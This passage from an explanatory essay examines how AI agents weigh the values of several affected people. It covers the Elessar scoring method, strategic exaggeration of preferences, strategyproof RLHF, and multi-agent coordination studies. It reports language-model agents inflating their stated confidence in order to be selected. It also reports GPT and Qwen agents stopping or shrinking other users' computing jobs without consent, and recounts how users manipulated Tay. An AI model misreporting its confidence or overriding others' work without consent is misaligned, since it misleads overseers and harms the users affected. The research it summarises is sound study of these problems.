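| Harold's privacy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent tells everyone, Frank loses nothing on pleasure or recognition and 0.5 on security. Harold loses the full 4 on privacy. The results for all three options are:

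| | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone has the smallest total loss, but telling only Grace has the best *Q*, because its largest single loss is only 2. The agent therefore tells only Grace, which also keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's ban. In *Elessar*, norms affect the decision only through the scores, which depend on whether an action complies and what sanctions it may bring.

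The result depends on *k*, and telling everyone wins once *k* rises above 0.75. It also depends on a threshold, *h*, which reflects the user's attitude to risk. If the gap between the two best options is smaller than *h*, and the top option isn't also best on both *S* and *R*, the agent may choose either. Here the gap is 0.33, so the agent could still post publicly if *h* is above 0.33.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe *R* as the worst-case regret of an individual, but the formula finds the largest loss on a single value. When the agent tells only Grace, Frank loses 5 in total, which is more than Harold loses under any option. Frank's loss looks small in *R* because it is spread over three values. If *R* measured each person's total loss, it would be 4 for posting publicly and 5 for telling only Grace, so the agent would post publicly.

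How someone divides up the values matters for the same reason. Pleasure and recognition have identical scores in this example. Merging them into one value with a weight of 4 would raise *R* to 4 for telling only Grace, the same as for the other options. The agent would then choose by the total and tell everyone.

Which option has the best total depends on how the values are scaled. VIKOR rescales every value to a range of 1, although Harold's privacy score varies by 1.5. If the agent instead multiplied the original scores by their weights and added them up, telling only Grace would have the highest total, at 8, compared with 6.5 for telling everyone.

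Better learning would not settle these questions. Watching Harold can show how he trades privacy against his other values, but not whether his weight of 4 represents a stronger feeling than Frank's 2. In the standard choice model, a person's choices don't determine the scale of their weights, so somebody has to decide how to compare one person's weights with another's.

### Testing the postures

Ajmeri and colleagues compared *Elessar* with three alternatives in a simulation of 580 agents, based on their survey of 58 students. The agents' users moved between eight places, including a library, a night-time hike and a drug rehabilitation centre, and each agent chose who could see its user's location. One alternative considered only the agent's own user, another followed the majority, and the third always chose the most restrictive policy that anyone involved preferred.

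| Posture | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elessar* | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

The worst experience is the lowest score anyone received in each interaction, averaged over interactions. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period.

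*Elessar* halved the worst losses compared with agents that served only their own users, and it also improved people's average experience. The better average makes sense because Frank is often the companion in someone else's post. An agent that ignores Harold helps Frank on that trip, but Frank is worse off on later trips when other people's agents ignore him.

The most restrictive policy did worst on all three measures, so an agent should not assume that caution is harmless, even after a few complaints about privacy. In some of the simulated situations, such as a hurricane or a hike at night, people may be safer if others know where they are.

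*Elessar*'s advantage over majority rule was smaller and less consistent. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, majority rule gave a slightly higher average (1.387 compared with 1.383), though *Elessar* still did better in the worst case.

The researchers set the scores in advance to match the survey, gave them to the agents, and used them again to judge the outcomes. The simulation therefore compares postures for agents that know everyone's values perfectly without having to learn them. A real agent would estimate Frank's values much better than his companions', so trying to protect the worst-off person could mean protecting whoever it had misjudged most. The simulated people also couldn't lie about their values.

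### Why people exaggerate

In the Times Square example, telling only Grace wins outright only if the weight on Harold's privacy is above 3. If his true weight is 2, he can get what he wants by claiming 4. Frank can then respond by claiming 4 for both pleasure and recognition, which makes public sharing win again. Limiting each person to a fixed total weight wouldn't prevent this, because Harold's pleasure, recognition and security are the same whatever the agent does, so he can move weight from them to privacy without losing anything.

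People can do this only if they know roughly how the agent combines their reactions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the rule. An agent could keep its rule secret, but then Harold couldn't check how much weight it gives him, and the agent would no longer be stating its posture.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. They use "principal" for everyone the robot assists, whereas for Murukannaiah and colleagues an agent acts for one principal and merely affects the others. Exaggeration is therefore a slightly different problem in each setting, because the robot is supposed to serve Harold, while Frank's agent has to decide whether to serve him.

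The robot uses a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function that would make its own behaviour match the average of everyone's demonstrations. Anyone who knows what the others will demonstrate can work out how to move that average. If there are $N$ people and person $i$ wants the average to be $t$, they should demonstrate

$$d_i = N t - \sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

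Suppose the agent averages privacy settings on a scale from 0 to 10. Frank sets 2 and Harold wants 7. If Harold is honest, the agent uses 4.5. To get 7, he would have to set 2 × 7 − 2 = 12, which is above the maximum, so he sets 10 and the agent uses 6.

Fickinger and colleagues proved that a person can calculate the best misleading demonstration efficiently even when the behaviour is more complicated, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. But exaggeration doesn't always help the person doing it. The first version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), simulated two people in a small grid. The second person did best by being honest when their tastes overlapped, but did better by misleading the robot when the first person wanted something entirely different. Harold therefore has the most reason to exaggerate when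 he and Frank disagree, which is also when the agent most needs an accurate estimate.

Fickinger and colleagues also point to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. In under a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it a great many extreme messages. Keeping a separate estimate for each person would help against the number of messages, since one person's thousandth complaint would change only the estimate for that person, but it wouldn't help against how extreme the messages were.

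### What protection costs

A rule can remove the incentive to mislead only by giving up something important. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if nobody can ever gain by acting strategically, either one person's choice decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. A rule that involves chance can also pick at random between rules of these two types. The theorem applies when people may have any preferences and only the outcome is at stake.

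Fickinger and colleagues got around it by making the signals themselves matter to people. Suppose a person's demonstration has real consequences for them, and they weigh those consequences β times as heavily as what the robot does later. (This β is unrelated to the one in the choice model.) If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, honesty is always the best strategy when β is greater than $M$.

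Smaller consequences also reduce the opportunities to gain from dishonesty. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. If a vote only affects the result, a third of a voter's possible preferences give them some opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly. If each voter also gets the option they vote for, and cares about it as much as the result, the share falls to one ninth.

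By this standard, Frank's own posts are the hardest of the three signals to fake. To persuade the agent that he cares more about recognition, he would have to post publicly and live with the result. A thumbs-up requires no sacrifice from him, and a complaint may require very little from Harold. If Harold instead stops going out with Frank, he gives up an afternoon with his nephew, so the agent should find that more convincing. But the agent shouldn't assume that people who stay silent don't mind, since complaining is harder for some people than for others.

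The agent could also use a rule that is harder to manipulate. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), existing methods that adjust the weight of each person's feedback largely assume that people are honest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when they aren't.

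In one of their examples, option A is worth 0.5 each to two people, Harold and Frank, while option B is worth 0.75 to Harold and nothing to Frank. An agent that maximises the total chooses A, because 1 is more than 0.75. If Harold reports that both options matter to him more than twice as much as they do, the agent switches to B. Harold then gains 0.25 and Frank loses 0.5.

In the worst case, one strategic person can make the outcome for the group almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that even a method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total with $k$ people. This is because, by Gibbard's result, such a method has to follow one person or restrict itself to two options, and in some situations the others get nothing either way.

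They propose accepting a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result. Their method estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median for each value. It then picks the policy that would do best under the least favourable weights the data allow. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If Grace sets privacy to 5 in the earlier example, the three settings are 2, 5 and 7, and the median stays at 5 when Harold changes his 7 to a 10. As the method gets more data from each person, the gain from lying shrinks, and so does the loss to the group if the number of people also grows.

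This suits a company with thousands of raters better than it suits a family. The median of two numbers is their average, so it gives no protection against exaggeration when only Frank and Harold are involved. The proof also assumes that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, but a public post brings recognition and reduces privacy at the same time. And a median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If Harold is the only relative with a reason to hide, his weight won't affect the result, whether he is exaggerating or telling the truth.

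Giving Harold his own agent wouldn't necessarily make his complaints more honest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked language-model agents to restate how confident they were in an answer, with the evidence held fixed. When only the agents reporting the highest confidence would be selected, they raised their figures by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scoring rule that penalised inaccurate confidence cut the increase to 0.070, but about half of the agents that could get selected by overstating their confidence still overstated it enough to be selected. The rule also depends on finding out whether each answer was right, and no later event would show how much Harold really minded.

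### When everyone has an agent

Current agents often don't negotiate a good result when each serves only one person, although this might be possible in principle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single *coordinator* that served everyone. The tasks involved sharing a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Everyone could never get everything they wanted, but sensible compromises were available.

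The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when team members could message each other. Scores for computing and software are the share of the best achievable value. Scores for the clinic are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

| | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
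|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The group orders and bookings are closest to Frank's situation. One user made a specific request that affected the others, such as paying more than an even share or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

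Selfishness was not the main cause. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had it in view, and only 19% to 36% of the time when they did not. Similarly, Frank's agent could publish a post while a message from Harold's agent was still unread.

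A coordinator sees all the requests together, so the comparison varies what the agent knows as well as whom it serves. Paliskara and colleagues measured the effect of that knowledge by rerunning group orders that had failed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% for trying again. Putting one agent in charge of the order was no better than trying again.

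Better instructions alone closed the gap in the clinic. The most effective set told every agent not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95.3% of cases, well above the coordinator's rate without them. Separate agents can therefore work well, but different fixes worked in the clinic and for group orders.

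A high total score can also hide conflict between users. When agents shared a computing budget, those built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 never did this, and it spread the benefits more evenly between users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

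Agents that reason alike can even fail their own users. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the tip raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Almost all the agents took the same road, although any agent on it could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all end up on one road.

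When people joined the groups, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The average over all twenty was 71 minutes, better than in the groups made up only of agents. But someone who had sent an agent would have waited nearly twice as long as someone who chose for themselves.
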